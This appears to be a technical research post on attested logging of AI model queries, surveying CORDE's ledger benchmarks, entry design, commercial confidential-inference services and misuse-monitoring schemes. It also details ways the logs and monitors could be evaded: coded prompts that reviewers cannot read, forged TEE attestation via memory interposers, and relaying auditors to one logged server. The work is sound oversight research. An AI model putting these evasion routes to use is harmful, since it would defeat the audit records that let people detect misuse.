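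The provider can always destroy the ledger. Users would see an error but could not tell it from an accidental crash, so Shiina and colleagues make the provider responsible for keeping the records available. If the log is meant to deter insiders, clients might need to adopt the stricter rule that Cheval and colleagues give for decryption and treat a lost log as a sign of misuse. Copies outside the provider's control would help more, and Shiina and colleagues mention mirrors for individual users as a possible extension.

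They also assume that the provider does not hide information in coded text, because the odd text would stay in the log for others to examine. An insider could similarly write prompts in a code that the model can interpret but a reviewer does not understand. This would leave the log complete but hard to read, although a long run of gibberish from one account might attract attention.

The remaining assumptions are that the TEEs are secure, that someone trustworthy has reviewed the software, and that the provider cannot impersonate a user. The last assumption is harder to accept when the suspect runs the provider, because the provider issues the user accounts.

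### What it costs to commit every reply

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on an H100 with the open model Qwen3-32B and a ledger running on three small confidential VMs. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks through imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Each of 723 tasks ran once with CORDE and once on a similar confidential system without a log. Tasks took an average of 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, a difference of 0.44%. The agent made the same calls and gave the same final answers on both systems.

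The percentage is low partly because the tasks are long. A task took about two and a half minutes and needed only 18.5 log entries on average, each of which took about 43 milliseconds to commit. If the insurer's summary takes two seconds, a single commit would add about 2%. That is several times the reported percentage, but most people would not notice the delay.

The test also checked whether the log was complete. The servers that received the agent's calls counted 13,402 requests, which matched the log entries one to one. Zhao recommends this kind of two-way comparison with an independent record. The result shows that the system worked when nobody was trying to evade it. For ordinary queries, usually only the caller has an independent record of the reply, so an auditor could not repeat the comparison for a caller who wanted to hide.

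The ledger reached its limit at about 877 commits per second with one-kilobyte entries. Beyond that point, adding simultaneous requests only made them wait longer. The time within which 95% of requests finished rose from 153 milliseconds with 64 at a time to 399 milliseconds with 256.

A provider that answers 10,000 requests per second, with one commit for each, would need

```
10,000 / 877 = 11.4, so 12 ledgers
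```

Twelve ledgers of this size have 36 nodes, which together use about 108 virtual CPUs. That is little hardware compared with the GPUs needed to answer 10,000 requests per second. But each ledger would be running at 95% of its capacity, so a cautious operator would add more ledgers. An auditor would also have to read all 12 logs, and the published list would have to include all their keys.

Batching reduces the number of commits. Suppose an attested program collects entries from all the inference machines for 10 milliseconds, builds a Merkle tree over them and commits only the root. Each batch holds about 100 entries, and the ledger receives 100 commits per second, which a single ledger can handle easily. The average reply waits an extra 5 milliseconds for its batch to close. Each receipt grows by seven hashes, or 224 bytes, to connect the entry to the batch's root. The guarantee stays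 the same as long as the stack holds every reply until its batch's root is committed.

Batching saves this much only if it happens in a shared place. If 200 inference machines each handled 50 requests per second and made their own batches, a 10-millisecond batch would usually be empty or hold one entry. Each machine would have to wait perhaps a second to collect a useful number of entries.

With batching, the ledger receives only roots, so it cannot number each caller's entries. The batching program has to number them instead, and that program needs its own protection against rollback. Someone also has to store the entries. If one goes missing, the batch will no longer match its root, but the entry cannot be recovered from the root.

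CCF can do the batching itself by signing one root for many entries. In Howard and colleagues' tests, a five-node ledger on larger machines reached 64,800 writes per second with 20-character messages. That figure counts replies that CCF sent before the commit, so it isn't directly comparable with CORDE's 877. CORDE's ledger signs after every entry to shorten the wait for each commit. Howard and colleagues found that producing a signature added about a millisecond to a request, so signing every entry may account for much of the difference.

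Streaming is more awkward. Chat services often send a reply a few words at a time, while the model is still writing. Under the strict rule, the stack would have to hold back the whole reply until it had committed the entry. The insurer's program needs the complete summary anyway, but a person in a chat window would have to stare at a blank screen. The stack could instead commit each piece before sending it. Guan gives a suitable way to link the pieces, slightly simplified here:

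```
chain(0) = H(request)
chain(i) = H(chain(i-1), H(i, piece i))
```

Each value depends on the request and every piece so far, so a missing or reordered piece changes all the later values. A stack that committed the latest value once a second, and held each second's text until that commit, would make about 20 commits for a 20-second reply. At 10,000 such replies per second, that would be 200,000 commits a second without batching.

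A compromise with less overhead would be to commit the request before the model starts and the full reply when it finishes. Someone who interrupted the process could receive most of a reply without its text being recorded, though the log would still contain the request with no answer.

### What should an entry contain?

An entry for the insurer's letter might look like this:

```
log:       public key of the ledger
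number:    4,212
caller:    insurer's account, with its signature on the request
request:   as the insurer sent it, and as the model received it
reply:     as the stack sent it
software:  measurement of the stack, hash of the model's weights
time:      timestamp from an outside authority
```

The caller's identity is the most important log field for catching an insider and probably the easiest to falsify. In a worked example by Zhao, a mail gateway records a suspicious email, but several users share the account, so the record cannot show who sent it. A signature helps identify the sender if only one person holds the key. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose results others can reproduce, has the client sign each request before submitting it.

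The log entry needs both the request the client sent and the version the model received, because software between them may change it. A gateway, for example, often adds instructions or default settings. If the log held only the client's version, it could show a harmless question when the model had received something else. Guan's design has a separate hash for each version, although the second is optional.

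The software field would show an investigator whether the caller used the public model or one without safety filters. The GPU's report does not cover the weights, so CORDE puts the weights' expected hashes in its measured software, which refuses to start the model if the actual hashes differ.

The log's numbering establishes the order of entries but not their times, which the provider's own machines could report incorrectly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI systems that score grant applications, with a timestamp from a trusted authority. The record also includes hashes of the application and the result, so an applicant could show which file the system scored.

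The law gives little guidance on these choices. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but as Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

The provider also has to decide whether the log holds the text of the request and reply, an encrypted copy or only their hashes.

| The entry holds | What the client can establish | What an auditor can establish | What an investigator can establish |
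|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | The log has its exact words | What every caller asked and received | What a suspect asked and received |
| Ciphertext | The same, with a key | Who used the model and when; the text only with a key | The same as with plaintext, once a key holder agrees |
| Hash only | Its own copy matches the log | Who used the model and when | Whether a text found elsewhere matches the log |

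A plaintext log is the easiest to search but the most dangerous to keep, because anyone who broke into it could read every policyholder's letter. An append-only log also makes it hard to delete personal data, a problem that the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address for blockchains. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the guidelines discuss encryption and salted or keyed hashes for when a blockchain must store some form of personal data. Deleting the decryption key makes an encrypted entry unreadable only until someone breaks the cipher, which the guidelines warn will eventually happen if the record lasts forever.

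If the provider held the key to encrypted entries, it could refuse to decrypt an executive's entries. Instead of a single auditor or court holding the key, several outside organisations could each hold part of it, like Cheval and colleagues' trustees, and use it only after someone had logged a request to decrypt. The insurer could then see whether anyone had decrypted its letters, and an investigator could read an executive's entries without the company's consent.

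A hash by itself discloses little, but short texts are easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a reply was "yes" can hash that word and compare. Vault therefore mixes a secret value, called a salt, into its hashes. Anyone with access to the salt can still check whether a suspected password appears in the log. HashiCorp warns that old entries can no longer be checked this way after an administrator disables the logger, even if they turn it back on, because Vault then creates a new salt. An insider could therefore make old entries useless by destroying the salt, without changing the log.

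Hashes also take up much less space than the full text. At 10,000 requests per second, the log grows by 864 million entries a day. If an exchange averages 5 kilobytes, keeping the full text takes about 4.3 terabytes a day, while 200-byte entries with only hashes and identifiers take about 170 gigabytes. When the log keeps the text, the cryptographic data adds little; Xing and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.9% for 21 kilobytes of conversation.

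A client with zero data retention might accept a log that holds only hashes, since the provider would not be keeping its prompts. Hashes would be a poor choice for an insider's queries, because investigators would need a copy of the text to match against them. They could show that a plan found on an executive's laptop came from the model, but if the executive had deleted every copy, they could learn from the log only that someone had used the account at a certain time. The provider could store encrypted full text for staff queries and only hashes for client queries, but then an insider would have a reason to pose as a client.

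### A complete log that nobody reads

Certificates that identify websites are recorded in public transparency logs, and major browsers reject any that are not. Even so, a problem visible in the logs can go unnoticed for a long time. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a company called Fina issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare operates transparency logs itself, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare admitted that its alerts did not cover that kind of certificate and were too poorly filtered to be useful anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates.

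The large number of legitimate entries was part of the difficulty. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that the company's alerts, which cover more than 650,000 customer domains, also picked up certificates that Cloudflare itself had issued and renewed for those customers.

A log of AI queries would be harder to monitor than a log of certificates. A website's owner can recognise a certificate that they did not request, but only someone who reads a query and understands its purpose can recognise misuse. CORDE also lets users read only the records about their own data, and the provider only those addressed to it. If a log of all queries had the same rule, the insurer could read its 4,212 entries, and a scheming executive might be the only person entitled to read the entries for their own queries.

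An outside auditor would therefore need access to every caller's entries, along with a key if they are encrypted. The auditor could not examine 864 million a day in detail and would have to select some. If the provider made the selection, it could avoid the awkward ones. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which designs an open network for running AI models, has a rule for choosing which jobs to audit that would also work here. It selects a receipt if

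```
H(H(receipt), public random value) / 2^256 < audit rate
```

The random value becomes public only after the deadline for logging the receipt, so nobody can predict the selection. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the operator can't secretly audit less. The network uses these audits to check whether its computers ran the model as claimed, but the same rule could select queries for a reviewer.

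With an audit rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor would receive 864,000 entries a day, far too many for people to read without software to sort them. If an insider sent 5,000 harmful queries, the chance that at least one would be selected is 99%. The chance falls to 39% for 500 queries and 0.1% for a single decisive query. The auditor could raise these chances by reviewing all staff queries and sampling only client queries, but that again depends on the log recording the right caller.

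## What do today's attested AI services prove about logging?

Companies that sell attested AI services today mostly use attestation to back a promise not to keep prompts. If the insurer bought such a service, its program would still check the server's measurements before sending a letter, but an auditor who read the measured code would be confirming that the code never logs the letter.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

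Apple set out this approach in detail before it launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* begins with the same problem the insurer has, that outside researchers generally cannot check a cloud AI service's claim that it does not log certain data. Apple's engineers describe two ways such a promise could fail by accident. A new software version might add routine logging that captures sensitive data, or a load balancer, which spreads requests among servers, might record thousands of complete requests while staff fix a fault.

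A provider that promised to log everything would worry instead that an update might quietly stop the recording, or that staff fixing a fault might query the model through a route the logger does not cover.

Apple built the PCC servers, which it calls nodes, without a remote shell, an interactive debugger or general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a node. A node runs only software that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can load more while it is running. It deletes a request's data after answering. Its security chip also picks new random keys for the data disk at every restart and never stores them, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

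These restrictions would be just as useful to a provider that wanted to prove logging. An administrator with shell access to a server can probably copy a prompt from it, and can probably also query the model without the query being logged. Removing such tools means an auditor has fewer ways to bypass the logger to rule out.

The user's device enforces the rules. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log. Before sending a request, the device gets a group of nodes from a load balancer and checks each node's certificate and attested measurements. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes running a release in the log can decrypt it. If Apple ran an unlisted version on some nodes, devices would not encrypt requests for them.

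Apple's log lists software releases, not the queries the insurer wants logged. A provider that wanted to prove that it logs queries would probably need both kinds of log, because clients have to agree on which version of the logger is genuine.

Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when the relevant software update arrived if that was sooner. It promised tools for studying the images and rewards for reporting flaws. A device might therefore send data to a node whose software outside researchers had not yet seen. If researchers later found that the software kept copies of prompts, Apple could not remove the release from the log unnoticed, but the copies might already be almost three months old. The images are compiled programs, and Apple offered only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers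 would have to work out much of the software's behaviour from the compiled code.

PCC also hides who sends each request. The request carries a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign the credential without seeing it. Apple can later tell that the credential is valid but not whose it is. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. These measures are meant to stop an attacker who has broken into one node from routing a chosen person's requests to that node. If Apple added a logger to PCC and changed nothing else, the log would show requests but not who sent them, so it would be of little use for catching an insider.

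A PCC user also has to trust Apple as the chip designer, the server operator and the maker of the devices that check the servers. Apple says it photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and that an outside observer monitors the checks before the server goes into service. The observer makes it harder for Apple to certify altered hardware, but the user has no signature from an independent chip maker, which the insurer would have with Intel and NVIDIA.

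Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes how TEEs let WhatsApp summarize messages without giving Meta access to them. Pogorelec reported in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) that Meta was bringing the system to its glasses. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production, but argues that their users still have to trust the hardware maker, the companies that run the network relays and the systems that monitor for abuse.

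The essay also mentions a copyright lawsuit in which The New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A provider that holds no readable chats has much less to hand over. The designers of OpenPCC (a standard, not the OpenPcc system) go further and argue, in an introduction that the Cloud Security Alliance published, that to keep prompts safe from subpoenas and theft, "they must not be stored at all". A service that followed this rule could not keep even an encrypted log of the insurer's letters.

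### What Cohere's clients can check

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made a similar promise to businesses in September 2026. Its Model Vault service runs models on machines reserved for a single customer, and the new encrypted version runs those models inside TEEs. Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that Cohere planned to open the code of the whole serving stack so that independent auditors could confirm that the stack does not log, export or leak data. *Remote Attestation*, part of the product's documentation, now describes the code as open.

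The insurer would install a small program from Cohere, called a proxy, on its own network. The proxy checks the deployment before it sends anything, and the procedure depends on the processor. With AMD SEV-SNP, the proxy sends a fresh nonce, receives the raw evidence and verifies the CPU's part itself, while NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's part. With Intel TDX, the deployment gets a token from Intel Trust Authority that lasts a few minutes, and the proxy verifies the token. These arrangements are called the background-check model and the passport model, respectively. In both, the proxy encrypts the letter with a key that the attestation ties to the confidential VM, so Cohere's load balancer handles only ciphertext.

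Cohere's measurements cover more of the software than the single measurement OpenPcc's client compares. They include the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the program that runs the model, and a policy on which software containers may run. On TDX, the result lists the four runtime registers as well as MRTD. If Cohere's stack contained a logger, removing it should change at least one of these values.

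The reference values come from what Cohere calls a reproducible build. Anyone who compiles the published source code should get the same files, byte for byte, so an auditor can read the code, rebuild it and compute the measurement that the chip should report. Cohere publishes the reference values as signed policies. On AMD systems, the proxy installs a policy only if its signature is valid and traces back to the right release process and to Rekor, a public transparency log.

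Together these steps give the insurer good evidence about which code handles its letters. The insurer still has to trust whoever reviews that code, the chip makers and, with TDX, Intel's checking service. Intel partly addresses the last of these by providing evidence that the service ran unmodified inside Intel's own TEEs. The insurer should also have someone review the proxy, because Cohere wrote it and it sees every letter before encryption.

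Each reply from Model Vault also includes an attestation certificate, which describes the machine, the software and the policy. Unlike a receipt from a logging service, it doesn't describe a log entry, and Cohere's documentation mentions no log of requests.

Cohere's Model Vault might need the fewest changes to prove logging of any service that clients can use today. Cohere could add a logger to the open code, rebuild it and publish a new policy. The proxy would then refuse any deployment that lacked the logger. But Model Vault gives each customer its own deployment, so the proof would show the insurer that its own vault logged every query but would not cover the machines on which Cohere's staff run the same models.

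### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI announced Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on OpenAI's product page, describes the product as combining confidential computing with "verifiable" controls to isolate customers' data while a model is running. The product was still in alpha and had no public price. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI refers to "attested confidential environments", is adding hardware for a wider release and has given no date for one.

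Even if the service is described as "attested", the insurer would still need to know whether its own program receives the evidence or only OpenAI's verdict, which software the measurements cover, and who outside OpenAI has read that software. Neither report mentions published code or reference values. Customers in the test may have been told more, but everyone else still has only a promise that the service can be verified.

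凤凰网 comments that AI companies are moving from promising privacy to building systems that prevent them from seeing clients' data, and may soon have to do so to sell to businesses. If that happens, the largest providers will have built most of what a proof of logging requires, including confidential GPUs and client programs that check attestation, although they will have built it to guarantee that they can't see clients' data.

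### Signed replies and pinned software

Some smaller services already give clients a signed statement about each exchange. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a TEE that signs every response over three things, shown here in simplified form:

```
signature over H( H(request), H(reply), time )
```

The client's software checks this signature before it passes on the reply. When the reply arrives in pieces, the software collects and checks them all first, so the user waits for the complete text. So OpenGradient's clients already accept the delay that would come from holding a reply until its log entry exists.

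The signature shows which TEE produced the reply and when, but the TEE can sign a reply without recording it anywhere. To turn the signature into evidence of logging, OpenGradient could add two fields:

```
signature over H( H(request), H(reply), time, log's public key, entry number )
```

The TEE's software would also have to wait for the log to commit the entry before signing, and an auditor would have to confirm that it waits. The client could then look up the entry.

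OpenGradient's proof has two other limits. First, OpenGradient validates a TEE's attestation when the TEE joins a public registry, and the client takes the TEE's keys from that registry, so the insurer would have no fresh evidence of what the machine was running that day. Second, OpenGradient offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies don't release the weights of their leading models, so the TEE presumably forwards requests for them to the company's ordinary API. In that case the signature covers the forwarding program, and the client learns nothing about what the provider's servers recorded.

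Phala, another vendor, runs the gateway to its models inside a TEE. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the client's software fetches a fresh TDX quote from the gateway, checks it locally and gets a receipt with each response. It compares the gateway's software with a list of accepted versions only if the client has supplied that list. A client that supplied no list would know it had reached a genuine TEE but not whether the gateway kept a log.

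Pinning means fixing the accepted versions in advance. The journal app solstone, which can send work too heavy for the user's own computer to an attested machine in Microsoft's cloud, uses the strictest form. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that its developers compile the expected values into the open-source app. Before it sends even a password, the app checks the evidence from AMD and NVIDIA and the record of what the machine booted. If any check fails, it sends nothing. To change what the app accepts, the developers would have to ship a new release to every user.

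Cohere's method is easier to maintain but gives less warning. Its proxy downloads new policies and installs any that have a valid signature. If Cohere's stack had a logger and a signed policy later approved a version without one, the proxy would accept that version unless the insurer or its auditor was watching the releases. A client that cares about logging would want either to pin the values or to have someone read each new policy before the proxy uses it.

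### Monitoring clients without reading their prompts

Providers have their own reason to keep records, which is to catch clients who misuse their models. Some misuse shows only as a pattern over many requests, and a provider that deletes each request after answering it will miss that pattern. Anthropic therefore introduced a 30-day retention period with its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic, the rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and changed the terms for organisations that had arranged zero data retention.

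In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for such patterns without their staff reading the text. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described Anthropic's system.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
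| Who holds the record | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the key | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | The flags from automated review |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of the alert | Not specified at the announcement |
| Attestation | Not part of the announcement | Not part of the announcement |

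In OpenAI's system, automated software looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a short signal. OpenAI can respond, for instance by restricting an account, and the customer can appeal and choose to share the text. OpenAI makes one exception to comply with the law on child abuse material. It keeps flagged images for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

The monitoring software has to read the text to classify it, so the customer's key cannot keep the text from that software. Whether the text goes any further depends on who controls the software. Suppose each signal gives one of 20 kinds of misuse and one of five levels of severity. The 100 possible signals carry less than seven bits of information, far too little to hold a prompt. But a programmer who could change the monitor might add a field for the text itself. Attestation could let a customer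 confirm that its key goes only to a version of the monitor that sends the short signal.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. The technical details were not public in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI later made Private Safety Processing one of the two parts of its privacy offering for businesses, alongside Private Inference. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety guardrails without making human access routine. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Updates are a problem for attested logging too, because every new version needs a review before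 clients can rely on it.

Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. One partner describes working out with Anthropic "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic does not list those conditions in the announcement, so outsiders cannot yet tell how narrow they are.

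If the insurer stored its own activity data under this scheme, it could answer its simplest question without any attestation, by looking up the policyholder's letter and seeing that an entry existed. But it would know nothing about anyone else's queries.

When customers hold the records, it is also the provider, rather than the customer, that needs to know whether the log is complete. Someone with an employee's stolen credentials, or a dishonest administrator at the customer, might delete entries before the monitor checked them. Anthropic could guard against this by checking the customer's copy against a 32-byte Merkle root for each batch of traffic, which would reveal nothing readable. The announcement does not describe such a check.

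This division of roles might also suit monitoring a company's own staff, though neither company presents its system that way. An outside auditor could take the customer's place and receive the flags and a record of every employee's queries. The record would be kept in storage that the auditor controlled, under the auditor's key, so an executive could not delete it or intercept the flags. The auditor would still need proof that the serving stack sent it every query, which attestation would have to supply.

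### Attestation across the major APIs

Most of the technology that such a proof needs is already on sale. In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, based on evidence from four large vendors (*Beyond Training*, 2026). For fifteen of them, the underlying technology was already in commercial production. The rating covers only whether the technology is available, and Ansari warns that it is ready only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

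Attested logging requires the operator's cooperation, which is a problem here because an executive planning a coup would be one of the people running the operator. A company with honest leaders could adopt it as a safeguard against later leaders, but leaders who already had something to hide could decline.

Clients have gained more access to attestation since Ansari's paper of 10 September. Kerner reported on Cohere's encrypted service six days later, and OpenAI's tests began in November. Tinfoil, a smaller vendor, offers an API that can replace OpenAI's in existing programs and checks attestation automatically. A business can also rent the hardware and run an open model itself. One customer told Google Cloud that it chose a confidential VM with a Blackwell GPU because it needed signed evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

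Clients of the largest providers can still check much less. OpenAI's customers have what the company calls a promise of zero data retention, and only those in the Private Inference test might also have attested evidence. Anthropic's plans for enterprise customers concern storage, keys and review.

None of these services attests that it must record a request before answering it. Anthropic comes closest to promising a record. It tells clients that it will keep their prompts for 30 days unless they have another arrangement, but it offers them no proof. Those clients have mostly objected to the keeping of a record, and few would have a reason to ask for evidence that it was complete.

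## How can a valid attestation coexist with missing logs?

Companies that sell private inference, in which a model answers prompts inside a TEE, usually promise that clients need not trust whoever runs the machine. NEAR AI (2026), for example, writes that confidential computing protects data "from the operator and the host". Often the client wants protection from a cloud company's administrator and trusts the AI service's own developers. A proof of logging has to hold even if the provider itself is dishonest. The provider writes the serving stack, chooses its settings and employs the people whose queries might be missing, and it may own the servers too.

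Such a provider could log all 4,212 of the insurer's letters while a few staff accounts used a route that wasn't logged. The attestation should rule this out, but it could pass every check and still mislead the insurer if it was forged, came from a different machine, or correctly identified flawed software.

### Forging the hardware's evidence

A TEE's encrypted memory sits in ordinary modules outside the processor. To cover the large memory of a modern server, Intel and AMD gave up some protection. Their encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

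Since autumn 2025, researchers have published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven says its attack, Battering RAM, needs hardware costing less than 50 euros and only limited access to a server's motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects single programs, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

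Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, which current servers use. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an interposer can also change what a DDR5 server reads from its memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of interposer | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
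| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read protected data and defeated attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Took an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and reused another computer's NVIDIA report |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Took over a TDX virtual machine and forged its measurement |

TEE.fail is probably the most damaging of these to a proof of logging. Chuang and colleagues observed encrypted memory traffic on an Intel server with the latest security fixes and recovered the key that certifies its attestation reports. They could then sign a TDX report containing any measurement, on any computer, without a TEE. A provider with such a key could run a stack with no logger and send the insurer a report containing the audited software's measurement, the correct nonce and a public key of the provider's choosing. The report would pass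 every step of the insurer's check, including the check for Intel's latest fixes. Intel can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but a provider that had extracted its own key would be very unlikely to report it.

The researchers also presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. A provider could use this trick to run the model on a GPU outside confidential mode, and the host's administrators could probably then send it prompts that bypass the VM.

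In DDRop, the interposer discards selected writes to memory, and the processor keeps reading the old data as if it were current. The attack does not require stealing a key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers switched a TDX virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored the original data so that the machine showed no sign of tampering. They also overwrote its launch measurement. A machine that started without a logger could therefore present the measurement of one with a logger.

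The log depends on the same hardware. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from an ordinary program running inside a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor. A ledger like CORDE's signs its records with this kind of key, so someone who had the ledger's key could sign a second history that omitted an executive's entries. The insurer's own entries would still run from 1 to 4,212, and only someone who had kept an earlier Merkle root could show that the history had changed.

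DDRop might also weaken CORDE's rollback defence, which assumes the ledger's protected memory is up to date. Rewinding one counter in a running ledger would presumably be harder, though, than changing a measurement at launch.

### Why "out of scope" matters here

These attacks require physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's system software. An intruder would find it hard to get both, but a company that owns the server already has them. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

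Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel's products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. This position is reasonable for a chip maker whose customers rent machines from large cloud companies, which guard their buildings and have little to gain from attacking their own tenants. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so servers with those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

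Because of the exclusion, the insurer can rely on an attestation only if whoever holds the machine does not tamper with it. If the provider holds the machine, the insurer again has only the provider's promise.

One response is to check where a TEE is as well as what it runs. Phala (2025) said after TEE.fail that "attestation alone doesn't prove where your confidential workloads actually run". Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are starting to verify a TEE's location, or to accept only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one such scheme, Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses link a TEE to a cloud operator even if the operator does not support the check.

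Proof of location would help if the AI provider rented its servers, because the attack would only work if the cloud company took part or failed to notice. If the provider owned the data centre, the same proof would only confirm that the machine was in a building the provider controlled. The insurer would then need an outside party to inspect and seal the servers, a larger version of the role Apple gives its observer, and to keep watching them afterwards.

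On AMD servers, a provider might be able to forge attestation reports without even opening the case. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor interferes with how the chip sets up its protections and can then forge valid reports. *Fabricked* (2026) exploits the same part of the chip. A client can often deal with a software flaw by refusing machines that report old firmware. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of Milan, one generation of AMD server processors. A provider with this seed could presumably also sign reports that falsely list newer firmware.

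### Evidence from the wrong machine

Even if the hardware and the evidence are genuine, the machine that produced the evidence may not be the one that handles the query. Many services try to rule this out by tying attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none stopped a relay attack, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The attestation protocol focuses on the server's software and neglects which server the client has reached.

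The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability register as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity rating. A lasting fix is still at the standards stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force's SEAT working group is using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a protocol has its intended properties. Even with a repaired protocol, clients would still have to trust the chip maker. OpenPcc encrypts each request to a key named in the attestation report instead of relying on a TLS connection, so Sardar's result may not apply to it.

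A relay is a greater danger to a client's secrets than to a log. An executive who wants an unlogged answer gains nothing by diverting the insurer's letter, and the missing receipt would make the insurer suspicious. A relay could do more to mislead an auditor. If an auditor asks 50 servers in turn for attestation, the provider could relay every connection to the only server that has a logger, and the auditor could get 50 valid reports from that one machine. Each chip has its own certified key, so the auditor should at least insist on 50 different identities, although a provider that had extracted keys from 50 chips could pass that test too.

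### When the TEE is genuine and the software is not good enough

The failures revealed in November 2026 had more ordinary causes. Researchers at the security company Dragos had spent several months sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake access keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried one of the keys, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers and cases of companies ignoring zero-data-retention settings.

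None of the three providers knew about its breach until the researchers called, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study. At one provider, the thief took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. In a separate case with no breach, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted the web addresses from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its model, and from about two thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained.

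OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company, which passes clients' requests to many providers through one API, then disconnected three providers. It also removed 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for one model, from its list of those eligible for zero data retention, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but it linked to an incident report by Phala, whose attested gateway was described earlier among today's services. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says Phala was apparently one of the three. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and has sent none since 11 November.

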